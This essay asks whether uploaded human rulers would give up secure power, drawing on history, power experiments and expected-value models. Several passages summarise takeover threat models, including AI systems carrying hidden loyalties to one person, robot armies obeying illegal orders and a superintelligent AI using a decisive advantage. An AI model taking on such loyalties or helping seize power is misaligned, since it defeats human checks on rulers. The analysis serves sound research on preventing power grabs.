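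Diocletian and Maximian are a closer match, since they resigned as emperor on the same day and only Maximian tried to return. But Maximian had resigned under pressure, and he had a son in revolt who could use a former emperor's support, while Diocletian had no son. Any two rulers will differ in ways like these, and there are too few cases to adjust for the differences.

Comparing the same ruler at different times removes differences in upbringing and most differences in temperament. Theodore Roosevelt kept his promise not to run in 1908, when he was popular and could probably have had the nomination, then broke it in 1912 after falling out with his successor, William Howard Taft. Caesar gave up his first dictatorship after eleven days and later accepted one for life. Yahya Jammeh conceded defeat, then refused to give up power a week later. Anyone who judged these men's characters by their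 first decisions would have predicted their second ones wrongly.

These reversals suggest that circumstances matter a lot, but the ruler may have changed as well. He is older, perhaps ill, and knows what retirement is like. Years in office may have made him greedier or more sure that nobody else can do the job. If he offers to leave in his fifth year but clings to power in his fifteenth, we can't tell from the record whether his situation changed, his character changed, or the offer was never sincere.

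Consistent behavior in very different circumstances is better evidence of character. Diocletian abdicated in 305, when his system of government was working, and refused to return in 308, when it was collapsing. He seems to have wanted to be out of power both times, although refusing in 308 was also the safer choice.

### Power in the laboratory

Experimenters can assign power and give everyone the same opportunity to keep it. *Benevolently bowing out* (Ratcliff and Vescio, 2013) describes two studies in which participants led a team in a simulated online competition and could then give up the leadership. Participants who scored high on interdependent self-construal, a tendency to define oneself through relationships and groups, were more likely to step down when they had clearly led badly than when they had clearly led well. When leaders could blame their teammates for the result, the trait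 made no significant difference.

National leaders can nearly always blame someone else. A president can blame a recession on foreigners or his predecessor, and frightened ministers may never tell him that he has failed. The participants also stepped down because they were bad at leading. This motive is a useful restraint, but it wouldn't move a ruler who was good at the job or believed he was.

Willingness to leave also depends on who would take over. In three studies reported in *(Still) waiting in the wings* (Ratcliff, Vescio and Dahl, 2015), leaders who had learned they were performing poorly gave more power to White male co-workers than to Black male or White female ones. Similarly, a king who would gladly retire in favour of his cousin might fight to keep out a rebel from another province, and historians who saw only one of these situations would misjudge him.

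*The essential tension between leadership and power* (Maner and Mead, 2010) examined leaders who protect their position at the group's expense. *Dominance and Prestige* (Maner and Case) describes the design. Some participants led a group and knew their role was safe, others learned that roles might change depending on how everyone performed, and a third set worked in groups of equals. Questionnaires measured how much each participant wanted authority over others (dominance motivation) and how much they wanted respect and admiration (prestige motivation).

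The experimenter then mentioned that one group member was especially good at the task. In a puzzle-building experiment, insecure leaders with high dominance motivation tended to make this person the timekeeper, a role with almost no influence on the result. In another experiment, they chose to send the skilled person away and keep someone inept. In a third, they withheld most of the best clues from their own group.

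Across the five experiments, however, leaders usually acted in the group's interest. Even those with high dominance motivation did so when their position was safe or their group was competing with a rival. Maner and Case suggest that unstable power may corrupt more than absolute power. That fits the frightened rulers who cling to office, but it doesn't show that secure rulers are ready to leave. Leaders in the safe condition used their power well and kept it, as Marcus Aurelius did, but they couldn't lose their role, so helping the group didn't require them to give up any power.

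Leaders who wanted admiration behaved better. They shared information and gave the skilled member an influential role even when this put their own position at risk. Washington's desire for fame looks like the same motive. But people who want admiration also tend to want authority. Scores for the two motives correlated at between 0.30 and 0.65 in this laboratory's studies, so it would be hard to pick leaders who had only the better motive.

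The closest follow-ups came from the same laboratory. Mead and Maner's *On keeping your enemies close* reports three experiments in which dominant leaders tried to be near people who threatened their power. In one, dominant participants whose position was insecure put their chair about 5 inches from a skilled subordinate's, compared with about 25 inches among equals.

*Unstable power threatens the powerful and challenges the powerless* found, using cardiovascular measurements, that people with power showed more signs of threat when they could lose it. In *Who Cries Wolf, and When?*, participants could pay to make dangers to their group look worse than they were, and those in privileged positions spent a larger share of their money on this. This complicates Maner and Mead's finding that leaders behave well when their group has a rival. A ruler might serve his country faithfully in a real emergency,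 then exaggerate a later threat to stay in office.

Power doesn't always make people behave worse. *Cheating at the Top* found that a dominant personality explained dishonesty more consistently than having power did, which suggests that it matters who the leader is. *When those who know do share* varied people's power and goals, and found that group goals made people share more information and that power didn't make them share less.

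*Leader corruption depends on power and testosterone* gives more reason to worry about power itself. In its first study, of 478 people, leaders were more corrupt when they had more followers and more freedom of choice. Its second study, of 240 people, followed leaders' decisions over time. More honest people made fewer antisocial decisions at the start, but their honesty didn't protect them from the effect of power. If the same is true of rulers, choosing an honest one would help at first, but he could still get worse in office.

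Leading a group in these experiments is very different from ruling a country. A laboratory leader controls a puzzle and some small payments for a short time. He hasn't spent thirty years pursuing the role, and he has no army. He also has no reason to fear prison if he steps down, which helps researchers because it removes one of the main selfish reasons to stay. But Sturm and Antonakis note in *Interpersonal Power* (2015) that power can profoundly change the person who holds it, and if the change takes years, a short experiment will miss most of it. The experiments are better at showing which motives exist than how strong they would be in a head of state.

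### Yudkowsky on the temptation of power

Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in 2008 that evolution made power tempting even to sincere reformers. In the human past, a man with power could leave more descendants by taking several wives and favouring his own children. But he would have attracted few followers by announcing that plan, and he would have struggled to hide it because humans are imperfect liars. He would have been more convincing if he honestly believed that the current chiefs were corrupt and that he would rule for everyone's good. If he then enjoyed power and began to favour himself, he would have had more children than a reformer who kept his promises. Evolution could therefore produce people who are sincere before they gain power and tempted afterwards.

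If Yudkowsky is right, a reformer's confidence that he would resist the temptation is almost worthless as evidence that he would. Suppose 95% of reformers who would resist feel sure that they would, and 90% of those who would give in also feel sure that they would resist. Feeling sure then raises the odds that a reformer would resist by only about 6%.

Yudkowsky thinks people can resist the temptation of power. After a reporter treated him unfairly, he thought about how easily he could publish a one-sided account of the reporter, and felt a surge of pleasure at that unchecked power. He recognised the feeling and overcame it within a few minutes. In Yudkowsky's view, Washington refused a crown without knowing anything about evolution, perhaps because he knew some history and thought of the temptation as a sin.

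Yudkowsky thinks that even someone who has beaten the temptation of power should look for strategies that avoid seizing it at all. He grants that someone might, in theory, have no ethical choice except to take power, but he would be very sceptical of anyone who claimed to be in that position.

The evolutionary story is plausible but hard to test, and Yudkowsky acknowledged that it needs changes to fit hunter-gatherer bands, whose members tend to be fairly equal. *Protecting the tribe from dominant leaders* lists the ways tribes limited their leaders, from ridicule and desertion to assassination. Maner and Case write that until about 11,000 BC people gained rank almost entirely by earning respect. If so, few of our ancestors had the chance to profit from tyranny. But tribes would hardly have needed to ridicule or kill leaders unless some people kept trying to dominate.

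One reader replied with an explanation that doesn't depend on a special instinct. Moral rules settle conflicts among people of roughly equal power, who do better by compromising than by fighting. Someone with overwhelming power can get his way without compromise, whatever his psychology.

Robin Hanson, the economist who wrote about uploads, questioned what anyone can learn from stories of resisting temptation. He pointed out that people who know about a common temptation like to collect memories of resisting it, and that a leader who now abuses his power may have dozens of such memories. Yudkowsky agreed that nobody should trust a person with a tyrant's power because of a few such stories.

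Other readers asked why a good person shouldn't take power if somebody worse would otherwise get it. The answer depends on what happens if he refuses. Suppose honest rule is worth 100 to society, corrupt rule is worth −100, and c is the chance that power corrupts the ruler. His rule is then worth 100 − 200c on average. If a rival with the same c would take power instead, refusing achieves nothing. If refusing keeps power divided, and divided power is worth 40, society does better under his rule only when c is below 30%. Since the people most likely to be corrupted also tend to be sure of themselves, a would-be ruler should not trust his own estimate of c.

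### Whether Washington was tempted

One commenter doubted that the crown would have tempted Washington much. Ruling a couple of million unruly settlers would have given him little he didn't already have as a rich slaveholder, and it would have been more dangerous and more work. He was ageing and childless, and he could leave power to comrades he trusted. Since nobody could have made him king, his conduct at Newburgh is a better example of resisting temptation.

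Washington gave up public office, but until he died he kept nearly unlimited power over the people enslaved at Mount Vernon. They numbered more than 300 by 1799. His will provided for freeing the 123 he owned, but only after his wife's death. If he had been averse to unchecked power in general, he should have given up this power first. American opinion condemned kings while the law protected slaveholders. Washington's restraint seems to have been a real part of his character, but one that during his lifetime covered only the kinds of power his society had taught him to distrust.

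Carl Shulman, another participant, objected that Yudkowsky understated how much people differ in their response to power, and argued that elections, Chinese party politics and Silicon Valley each promote different types of people. Another reader added that some institutions manage to fill a powerful post while keeping out those most likely to abuse it. Yudkowsky replied that he had never called the temptation impossible to resist, and that people who find ways to check power deserve far more praise than benevolent rulers do.

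The history of the Roman dictatorship supports the emphasis on institutions. Institutions still depend on individuals to uphold them, but each person needs much less virtue. The Chilean commanders who stopped Pinochet in 1988, for example, gave up far less than a king does when he abdicates.

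## Which reasons for leaving would apply to an upload

An upload would have a human mind but lack many of a human ruler's circumstances, such as an ageing body and perhaps an army of people who could refuse her orders. Past rulers left partly because of what they wanted and partly because of their circumstances, so each reason has to be checked separately.

### The decision rule for a secure upload

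The earlier examples used a ruler who valued staying in power at 100, retirement at 80 and overthrow at −200. With a 90% chance of holding on, trying to stay was worth 70 to him, so he retired. Suppose he is now an upload, and copies of himself or loyal machines raise his chance of holding on to 99.9%. Trying to stay is then worth

0.999 × 100 + 0.001 × (−200) = 99.7

The ruler likes power no more than before, but he now stays because retiring is worth only 80 to him, less than trying to stay. Even if overthrow were ten times as bad, at −2,000, trying to stay would be worth 97.9, more than the 80 from retiring.

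When a self-interested ruler is almost certain to keep power, he leaves only if he would rather be retired than rule. A ruler who left because he expected to be overthrown would therefore stay as an upload, while one who left because he preferred private life would still leave, provided he kept that preference.

The 99.9% is only an illustration. An upload could also be one of the most vulnerable rulers in history, if somebody else owned the computers she ran on and could switch them off. How uploading affects most of the reasons below depends on arrangements like these.

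| Reason for leaving | Example | Probable effect of uploading | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Needing soldiers and officials | Pinochet | Weaker | Whether copies or machines can replace them |
| Age and fatigue | Charles V | Much weaker | Whether the upload can still get tired |
| Installing an heir | Murad II | Mostly gone | Whether she wants a successor unlike herself |
| Fear of overthrow | Kaunda | Weaker if she is secure | Rivals, and who controls the hardware |
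| Safe retirement | Yeltsin | Stronger or weaker | Who holds her backups |
| Reputation | Washington | Could survive | Whether she has independent peers |
| Belief in a rule | Sulla, on Vervaet's reading | Survives at first | Whether the rule covers her kind of power |

### Replacing soldiers and officials

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, explains how a ruler might stop needing human helpers. Even dictators now rely on other people to fight, govern and work, and people's reluctance to obey illegal orders has been an important check on rulers. Sufficiently advanced AI could do all these jobs while staying loyal to one person. Strikes would then achieve little, and a successful coup leader could replace even the allies who had helped him. The paper discusses AI, not uploads, but an upload could use the same AI systems.

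Forethought describes several ways this could happen. During a military crisis, a head of state could insist that robot soldiers obey him as commander-in-chief. If their designers trained them to follow both the law and the head of state, without specifying which took priority, they might carry out some illegal orders. The head of an AI company could give its systems a hidden loyalty to himself and have each generation pass it on to the next, until some of these systems controlled the army's weapons. A small group could also keep the most capable systems to itself and use them to design weapons or hack the army's machines. It might not need the whole army, since past coups have succeeded with a few battalions when other forces stayed out.

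In an earlier example, a defeated president needed help from four groups, each with a 70% chance of agreeing, so he had a 24% chance of getting all four to help. If machines that obey 99.9% of the time replaced three of the groups, his chance would rise to about 70%. If they replaced all four, it would be 99.6%. One group of humans who can still refuse is therefore a serious obstacle, even when machines have replaced the other three.

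Forethought doesn't expect AI systems to obey leaders blindly by default, because there will probably be pressure to build systems that follow the law. Its recommendations include buying military AI from several suppliers and preventing any one person from directing enough of it to stage a coup. If governments did this well, an AI system might refuse an uploaded ruler's unlawful order, much as the Chilean air force commander refused Pinochet's in 1988, and the upload's hold on power would be no more secure than Pinochet's was.

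An upload might also staff her government with copies. Shulman's *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* argues that evolutionary pressures would favour groups of related copies whose members are willing to sacrifice themselves for the group. The philosopher Nick Bostrom quotes Shulman's further suggestion that a state could save one carefully vetted, loyal upload and start billions of copies from the saved version to fill the army, police and civil service. The state would replace each copy after a short period, before its opinions had time to change.

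But a ruler's own copies might not be loyal to her. A copy of an ambitious woman would be ambitious too, and the copy who ran the army would have the same reasons to seize power as anyone else in that job. Suppose she appoints ten copies as commanders, and each has a 1% chance of turning against her. If they decide independently, the chance that all ten stay loyal is about 90%, the level at which the ruler in the example retired. If they think so alike that they all make the same choice, the chance is 99%, but any revolt would include every commander. Bostrom points out that such a group works because its members share a goal, and that being copies of one person doesn't guarantee this. A ruler would need some way to shape her copies' motives.

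She would also need electricity, working computers and somebody to guard the buildings. Until machines did that work, a few technicians would have the kind of power over her that soldiers had over kings.

### Age, fatigue and heirs

Diocletian, Murad II, Charles V and Washington were all ill or worn out when they left. An upload wouldn't have a physical illness such as gout unless someone simulated it. But Washington complained that his troubles had worn out his mind more than his body, and an upload might tire in the same way, since a copy that never tired might not be faithful. At the speed in Hanson's illustration, about 260 times that of a biological human, she could recover by taking a year's holiday in a day and a half of calendar time. She could also go back to a rested earlier copy of herself, but she would lose every memory made since then. A ruler who did this often would have trouble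 keeping track of her own policies.

Some weariness, such as boredom or a dislike of being attacked in the newspapers, comes from the job itself. This would carry over to an upload, but historians can't say how much of Washington's wish to go home came from this kind of weariness.

Age also ends the reigns of rulers who never abdicate, because they die. Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone* describes death as a natural brake on the persistence of any set of values or power structure. *AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2022) includes ageing and death among the past sources of instability, along with foreign intervention. A king who wants to help his heir through the first years of a reign has to abdicate before he dies. An upload who doesn't expect to die has no such deadline and can keep an heir waiting indefinitely.

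An uploaded ruler might still step down for someone she loved or thought better suited to the job, but her most convenient heir would be a copy of herself. Handing over to a copy would be more like taking a rest than giving up power, because her subjects would live under the same opinions and habits as before, even if the original retired completely and kept no influence.

### Fear of overthrow and safe retirement

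Backups could make leaving easier for an upload who isn't secure in power. In an earlier example, a ruler with a 90% chance of holding on to power stayed because a 10% risk of ruin after leaving cut the value of retirement from 80 to 52. Suppose an upload hides copies of herself where her successors can't reach them, and this lowers the risk to 1%. Retirement is then worth 77.2, more than the 70 she would get from trying to stay, so she leaves.

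The same backups would also make overthrow less bad. If an overthrown upload can expect to survive somewhere in a kind of exile, overthrow might be worth −20 instead of −200. Trying to stay is then worth 88 at the same 90% chance of success, and she stays after all. Like a comfortable exile, backups make both leaving and losing less frightening, so they help persuade her to leave only if they protect her better after she resigns than after she is defeated. For example, other governments might promise to protect the backups of rulers who resign and to withhold that protection from those who fight.

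The numbers also depend on her thinking of a restored backup as herself. If she sees it as someone else with her memories, having a backup is little comfort.

An uploaded ruler would be in danger if a successor obtained a backup of her, because the successor could run, edit or punish it. Roger Dearnaley, who writes on AI alignment, argues that torture and mind control would be far more effective in a virtual world than in the physical one. If ruin were worth −10,000, even a 1% risk of it would reduce the expected value of retirement from 80 to about −21. Staying in power would still be worth about 90 to a secure upload, because her chance of falling is only one in a thousand. She could therefore have a strong reason to stay even if she disliked ruling. Retirement would be safe for her only if she, or someone she trusted, kept control of the computers.

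### Reputation and belief in a rule

A ruler can want the fame that comes from leaving. In the earlier example, a ruler with a 99% chance of holding on left if this extra fame was worth more than 17 to him. The threshold rises to 19.7 at a 99.9% chance, and to a little over 20 for a perfectly secure ruler. Greater security therefore hardly raises the threshold, and it should increase the fame, since nobody could say that the ruler was about to fall anyway.

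But rulers value fame only if it comes from people whose opinion they respect. Washington cared what Congress, his officers and later generations would think. A secure upload might have no equals, and her copies would be a poor audience because they would share her faults. She might also be able to force people to admire her. Seth Herd, another writer on AI alignment, considered the case of a human who commands a superintelligent AI. He thought forced admiration would hardly satisfy someone who wanted approval, and that the easiest way to earn approval would be to give people what they wanted.

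Herd may be right, although many dictators have seemed to enjoy crowds who had to attend. The larger difficulty is that a generous ruler can be admired without leaving. Under the rule, only the extra fame from leaving matters, and that may be small for an upload who is already famous for feeding everyone.

Belief in a rule does not depend on anyone's power to enforce it. A ruler who would be ashamed to stay past her term would feel the same shame at p = 0.999 as at p = 0.9. If that shame outweighs the 19.7 she gains by staying, she leaves even if leaving brings her no fame. A faithful copy would start with the original's belief, so this is the reason for leaving most likely to apply to an upload.

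However, the belief may not fit her situation. Sulla knew what Romans thought a dictator was for, but there is no custom about how many copies of one person may run a government, or how much faster than her subjects a ruler may think. Washington distrusted monarchy but kept slaves. An upload who would refuse to be president for life might similarly see nothing wrong with making every minister a copy of herself, since each copy would leave office when its term ended.

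Clever advice could also weaken the belief. In the discussion of his argument, Herd agreed that good people might not take over the world even if they could do so without bloodshed. But he expected them to abandon their scruples if a reliable AI told them that things would go worse otherwise, and he thought this would be sensible. His prediction is worrying for anyone relying on an upload's principles to limit her, because she could hear or come up with a good argument for making an exception.

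She might also be able to edit her own mind, removing an inconvenient belief or protecting it from later change. Her belief in a rule could therefore be weaker or much stronger than a human's.

### Why people might not use an overwhelming advantage

Bostrom asks what a group would do if it gained a decisive strategic advantage. *Superintelligence 7* (KatjaGrace, 2014), a guide to his discussion, defines such an advantage as a lead in technology and other resources sufficient for complete world domination. Bostrom gives several reasons why humans might not use this lead, and concludes that a superintelligent AI would be more likely to use it. An upload would resemble the humans in some ways and the AI in others.

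People usually get less out of each extra unit of money or territory. Few would bet everything they own on a coin toss that might double it. Many stop when they have enough, refuse to do certain things whatever the benefit, or act as they think their role requires. A faithful upload would share these tendencies.

Most of these reasons, however, discourage people from taking power and would do less to make a ruler give it up. For an upload who already rules, the gamble is leaving, not staying. Bostrom also suggests that people hesitate to seize power because revolutions often disappoint those who start them, and because the step may be irreversible and unprecedented. Giving up control of the world would be both, so the same caution could keep an upload in power.

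Conspirators also have to fear one another. Bostrom points out that if 60 people in a group of 100 can take power from the other 40, then 35 of the 60 could exclude the remaining 25, and 20 of those 35 could exclude the last 15. So each of the original 100 has a reason to keep the existing rules. Several uploads of different people would face the same problem. A single upload would avoid it if its machines were reliably loyal, but might face it if it had ambitious copies.

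The prospect of heavy losses also restrains people. The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949. Bertrand Russell and the mathematician John von Neumann were among those who favoured threatening or launching a first strike to keep it that way. In 1946 the American government instead proposed the Baruch Plan, under which it would have handed its monopoly to an international agency. Stalin refused, since other countries could easily outvote the Soviet Union.

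The American decision not to conquer the world while only the United States had nuclear weapons is weak evidence of restraint, because the attempt would have required an appalling war. Bostrom imagines a more advanced power that could disarm every other country at the press of a button without hurting anyone. Such a power would be much more tempted to take over. He adds that digital minds might not fear retaliation that killed nine-tenths of them if backups could immediately replace the dead.

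People disagree about whether anyone will ever have such a lead. Writing in KatjaGrace's guide, the AI researcher Paul Christiano notes that new technologies usually spread before one small group can dominate everyone else. He estimates that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need a roughly 10,000-fold rise in productivity to outcompete the rest of the world, which he thinks is possible but unlikely. If he is right, an upload would have serious rivals, and many of the old reasons for leaving would still apply to her.

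### Whether secure power would make an upload better

Dearnaley argues that nobody should trust uploads with superhuman power, because they would be as self-interested as the humans they came from. People have consciences and can love one another, but they have always needed locks and police. Stalin had human values and was still a disaster for the people he ruled. Dearnaley thinks even a very moral upload could become an autocrat who micromanaged everyone's lives. He doesn't believe virtual palaces would satisfy such rulers, since they would also want admiration, security and the power to make others behave as they thought right.

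Dearnaley expects that if uploads could improve their own minds, there would be a race whose winner would dominate the other uploads as well as biological humans. He would give each person one vote to share among all their copies, and ban or closely supervise most of the advantages of being digital. A trustworthy AI, at least twice as intelligent as the smartest upload, would enforce the law. He therefore thinks people must work out how to make AI trustworthy before they can safely upload anyone.

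Dearnaley acknowledges that autocrats may be a biased sample of humanity. His conclusion holds even if they are, since one bad winner would be enough. But selfish rulers can still leave. Many selfish Roman dictators presumably resigned because other people could punish them for staying. Dearnaley's proposals would put uploads in a similar position, although everyone would then depend on the AI that enforced the rules.

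Herd reaches almost the opposite conclusion about secure power. In 2026 he and a writer who uses the name cousin_it privately exchanged and revised statements for about ten rounds before publishing both. They discussed a person who commands an obedient superintelligent AI, so their arguments apply to uploads only by analogy.

According to Herd, past rulers behaved badly largely because they were insecure. Losing power could mean torture and death for them and their families, and the competition to gain and keep it made them worse. They also needed to take things from their subjects. Russian nobles who freed their serfs would have become poor, and Leopold II of Belgium brutalised the Congo for rubber. Frightened or ambitious subordinates also lied to them. One Soviet official promised Khrushchev to triple his region's meat production, then slaughtered so many animals that he crippled production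 for years. Herd thinks incompetence of this kind has killed far more people under dictatorships than malice has.

A ruler with secure power and an honest, superintelligent adviser would have none of these problems. She could make everyone rich while giving up almost nothing. Herd believes that most people wish others more good than harm, and that they improve when they are safe and hear honest criticism. He expects them to become kinder over decades or centuries of reflection. He estimates a 90–99% chance that control by one powerful person would turn out well or very well, and a 1–10% chance that the ruler would be truly horrible, but stresses how uncertain both figures are. He would still prefer not to give one person such power, but thinks doing so may be less dangerous than letting many rivals command AIs that can invent new weapons.

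cousin_it thinks that subjects suffer most when the gap in power is greatest. His best example is also Leopold, who treated Belgians well while he was treating the Congolese horribly. The same man ruled both at the same time, so his temperament and personal safety can't explain the difference. Herd can reply that only the Congo had rubber to take, but Belgium also had a parliament that could restrain its king. The case therefore can't separate greed from unchecked power.

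cousin_it points out that a ruler who needs nothing from people would have no reason to keep them, though she might not exploit them either. He compares their position to that of Native Americans, whose labour the early United States didn't need. Even a well-meaning ruler could impose her religion or ideology on everyone. He also doubts that she would keep an honest adviser, since rulers have usually preferred people who agree with them. If there were several such rulers, those who devoted the fewest resources to ordinary people would probably win.

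Another participant doubted that comfort leads to moral growth. He asked readers to imagine a three-year-old whose AI gives him whatever he asks for, and who faces no difficulty unless he requests it. The child would probably not grow into the best version of himself, and it isn't obvious that an adult would do much better.

The laboratory evidence described earlier gives Herd some support, because leaders who craved authority treated their groups better when their own position was safe. But in another experiment, honest people became more corrupt as they used power, and neither experiment lasted nearly long enough to test a change over decades. Bhutan's fourth king was about as secure as a real monarch can be, and he limited his own power but also stripped many of his subjects of their citizenship. It would be useful to know whether monarchs with secure thrones were generally kinder.

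Even if Herd is right about kindness, an upload might not limit her own power. Herd thinks that someone with secure power is unlikely to commit to a fixed path or set of ethics, because that would mean giving up freedom. He finds this reassuring, since a ruler who can change her mind can correct her mistakes. But for the same reason, she is unlikely to commit to limits she can't later remove, so on his account, people's good treatment would depend on her continuing to want it.

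Kindness could even be a reason to stay. Suppose an upload believes she does more good than any likely successor would, and this belief adds 30 to the value she places on ruling. At p = 0.999, she values staying at almost 130 and retirement at 80. She would leave only if she cared a great deal about people governing themselves, even if they governed less well than she could.

### Accepting limits without leaving

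An upload who wouldn't retire might still let other people remove her. Suppose removal means safe retirement, worth 80, and she accepts a 5% chance of it. Her position is then worth

0.95 × 100 + 0.05 × 80 = 99

Unlimited power was worth 99.7 to her, so she loses only 0.7 by accepting the limit, but would lose 19.7 by retiring at once. Even with a 30% chance of removal, she would lose only 5.7. A modest wish for approval, or a weak belief that rulers should answer to someone, could be enough to persuade her to accept the limit. Safe retirement does nothing to make a secure ruler leave, but it could let her accept a real check on her power while losing little.

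If removal means ruin at −200, accepting the same 5% chance of it lowers her expected value by 14.7. The check might also restrict what she could do while in office. If that cut the value of ruling from 100 to 90, her expected loss with safe removal would be 10.2, still about half of what she would lose by leaving.

Any limit on an upload's power has to be one that she can't undo. An upload who agrees to annual elections but keeps the only keys to the computers, or the loyalty of the robot army, can still refuse to leave. If she gives up that control, she has to trust the people who can remove her to retire her rather than delete her. Dictators doubted promises of amnesty because of the same commitment problem.

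An AI that enforces a constitution might protect a retired upload from her successors and protect everyone else from her. Forethought describes one with copies in several places, so that nobody can easily destroy it, and an original version that can be reloaded to check that later AIs still follow the constitution. But if she wrote the constitution and nobody could amend it, she would still get her way on everything it covered, even if she had retired completely.

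## Whether restraint would last across many uploads and long spans of time

An upload who accepts limits on her power would have to keep accepting them, perhaps for centuries, and she might be only one of many uploads with power. Restraint that is reliable on one occasion can still fail if it has to hold many times. Nobody has measured how restrained uploads would be, so the probabilities in the calculations below are illustrative.

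### Many uploads at once

Suppose ten uploads of different people each have an independent 90% chance of showing restraint. The chance that all ten show restraint is 0.9 to the tenth power, or about 35%. With fifty uploads, it is about 0.5%. These figures matter if any one upload could seize control before the others could stop her.

The odds are much better if the restrained uploads can stop the rest. If it takes seven of the ten to do that, there is about a 99% chance that enough of them will be restrained. Adding more uploads then helps, since the chance that at least 35 of fifty are restrained is above 99.9%. But a larger group is safer only if its typical member is fairly reliable. If each upload has a 60% chance of restraint, the chance that at least seven of ten are restrained is 38%, and the chance that at least 35 of fifty are is only about 10%.

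Counting uploads also assumes that they are about equally powerful. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), which discusses groups of AI agents, argues that a group can restrain a power-seeking member only while she is weaker than the rest combined, and that power is often heavily concentrated at the top. If one of the ten uploads owns most of the computers, the other nine can't stop her, so the outcome depends on the 90% chance that she restrains herself. Copying could create this imbalance quickly. If an upload doubled her numbers every day, there would be 16 of her after four days, against nine opponents. Dearnaley's rule that all copies of a person share one vote would keep her from outvoting the others, but she could still defeat them by force.

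Ten copies of one person are unlikely to decide independently, because they start with the same beliefs, memories and weaknesses. An argument that persuades one of them to take power will probably persuade the others. If they always decide alike, the chance that all ten show restraint is 90%, the same as for one copy. There could also be a middle case, where a shared influence determines all ten decisions half the time and the copies decide independently the other half.

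| How the ten uploads decide | All ten restrained | At least seven restrained |
|---|---|---|
| Independently | 35% | 99% |
| Alike half the time | 62% | 94% |
| Always alike | 90% | 90% |

Using copies of one person helps if every upload has to be restrained. If the uploads are supposed to check one another, using copies raises the chance of failure from about 1% to 10%.

Copies of one person would diverge over time. Robin Hanson, replying to Carl Shulman in *Shulman On Superorgs*, points out that copies who adapt to different tasks may be hard to merge back into one mind. A copy who had commanded the army for ten years would have faced different temptations from one who had run the schools. As they diverged, they would become better at checking each other, but it would be less likely that all of them stayed restrained. Uploads of different people may also be less independent than they look.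 Uploads of ten of Washington's fellow planters would have differed in temperament, but probably all of them would have kept slaves.

### A thousand years in one calendar year

Suppose that a single upload has a 1% chance each year of abandoning restraint for good. The chance that she is still restrained after a century is 0.99 multiplied by itself a hundred times, or about 37%. If she runs a thousand times faster than a biological human, she experiences a thousand years in one calendar year. If the 1% chance applies to each year she experiences, the chance that she is still restrained drops below half after about 25 days and is about one in 23,000 by the end of the calendar year.

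The risk that an upload will abandon restraint can grow with subjective or calendar time, depending on its source. Boredom, resentment and clever arguments for making an exception come from an upload's own thinking, so a faster upload reaches them sooner. Wars and elections happen in calendar time, unless everyone else has sped up too. Speed also makes supervision harder. An upload running 1,000 times faster than a human would have about 83 subjective years between monthly reviews by a human committee.

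A group of uploads has the same problem. If ten independent uploads each have a 1% yearly chance of lapsing, the chance that at least seven are still restrained after a century is about 3%. But if the others notice any lapse and replace that upload by the end of that year, the group fails only when four or more lapse in the same year, and its chance of lasting a thousand years is about 99.8%. Repairing lapses quickly therefore helps far more than choosing slightly more reliable uploads.

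This result again assumes that the uploads lapse independently. If there is also a 0.1% chance each year that something makes all ten lapse together, the chance of lasting a thousand years falls to 37%. Lapses also have to be repaired quickly relative to the speed at which the uploads run. The United States took about eleven years to write a two-term limit into its Constitution after Franklin Roosevelt broke the custom. An upload running a thousand times faster than a human would live through about 11,000 years in that time.

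### Whether the risk stays constant

If the risk of an upload abandoning restraint stays at 1% a year, a thousand years of restraint would make the next year no safer. Habit might lower the risk, since an upload who has obeyed limits for decades may stop thinking about how to escape them. Secure power might also lower it, if Herd is right that it improves people.

The risk can also appear to fall when no upload has changed. Ord (2023), in *The Lindy Effect*, shows that this happens when each thing has a constant risk of ending but nobody knows how large that risk is, because observers learn which things are robust as others end. Suppose half of all uploads have a 0.1% yearly chance of lapsing and the other half 1.9%, for an average of 1%. After a century, most of the lapses will have been in the riskier half, and the average yearly risk among the uploads who are still restrained will be about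 0.35%. About 18% of the original group will stay restrained for a thousand years, compared with one in 23,000 if everyone's yearly risk were exactly 1%.

A long record therefore justifies more trust whether habit made the upload reliable or she was reliable from the start, but it can't show which. Engineers likewise can't tell from a single machine's record whether it has improved or always had a low failure rate. According to *On the Statistical Modeling and Analysis of Repairable Systems* (2007), Proschan found that pooled failure records from several aircraft looked as though failures became rarer with time, although each plane seemed to have its own constant rate. The source of an upload's reliability matters when somebody restores an old backup. The backup is reliable too if she always was, but if she became reliable through long practice, it lacks the benefit of that practice.

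The risk might also rise. In one of the experiments described earlier, honest people became more corrupt as they used power, and an upload could use it for much longer. *Alignment as uploading with more steps* predicts that an upload will drift away from the original person's state of mind unless someone takes deliberate countermeasures. The upload would probably approve of how she had changed, but she would be judging by her new standards. A commenter on *A world of competing human emulations is a world I would actually want to live in* guessed that people's earlier selves would have shared only about a tenth of their satisfaction with their changed values, and could easily imagine being horrified by a future self after hundreds of years of such changes.

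Restraint can disappear from a population even if no individual gives it up. Shulman argues that in a fully competitive market, uploads would earn barely enough to pay for the computers they run on, so a group with even a modest productivity advantage could outbid the others for hardware. If unrestrained uploads started as a tenth of the population and their numbers grew 5% a year faster than everyone else's, they would make up half the population after 45 years.

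### Who would hold the power

How likely an upload is to show restraint depends heavily on how she came to power. In *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover*, Davidson (2025) argues that a person who took over the world would probably be worse than one picked at random. People vary enormously in how moral they are, and he expects those willing to seize power to have more of the "dark triad" traits of narcissism, manipulativeness and psychopathy. They might also be sadistic or vengeful. Davidson calls the piece a rough research note, and it mainly compares human takeover with AI takeover.

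He also suggests that whether someone would seize power depends less on their long-term goals than on how much they respect the law and other people's freedom. If so, a usurper is even less likely to be restrained than to be kind. She may have generous plans for everyone, but she has already shown that rules don't stop her. Suppose half of all people are restrained, and 1% of them would seize power if they could, compared with 20% of everyone else. Then only about 5% of those who seized power would be restrained.

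Davidson sees some reason for hope in the fact that people with these traits often behave badly to get something. A ruler who already has amazing technology and plenty of everything would have less reason to mistreat anyone. This argument has the same gap as Herd's, because a ruler can treat people well without giving up power. Taking over with obedient machines might also require less intrigue and violence than past coups did, and so attract a different kind of person.

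The alternative is for other people to choose a trusted candidate before she has any power, as Congress chose Washington. *Uploading Brain into Computer* (2018) argues that the first person to be uploaded should be selected especially carefully because the upload would start out with that person's personality and values. Shulman thinks humanity might do best by selecting, testing and cultivating benevolent early uploads.

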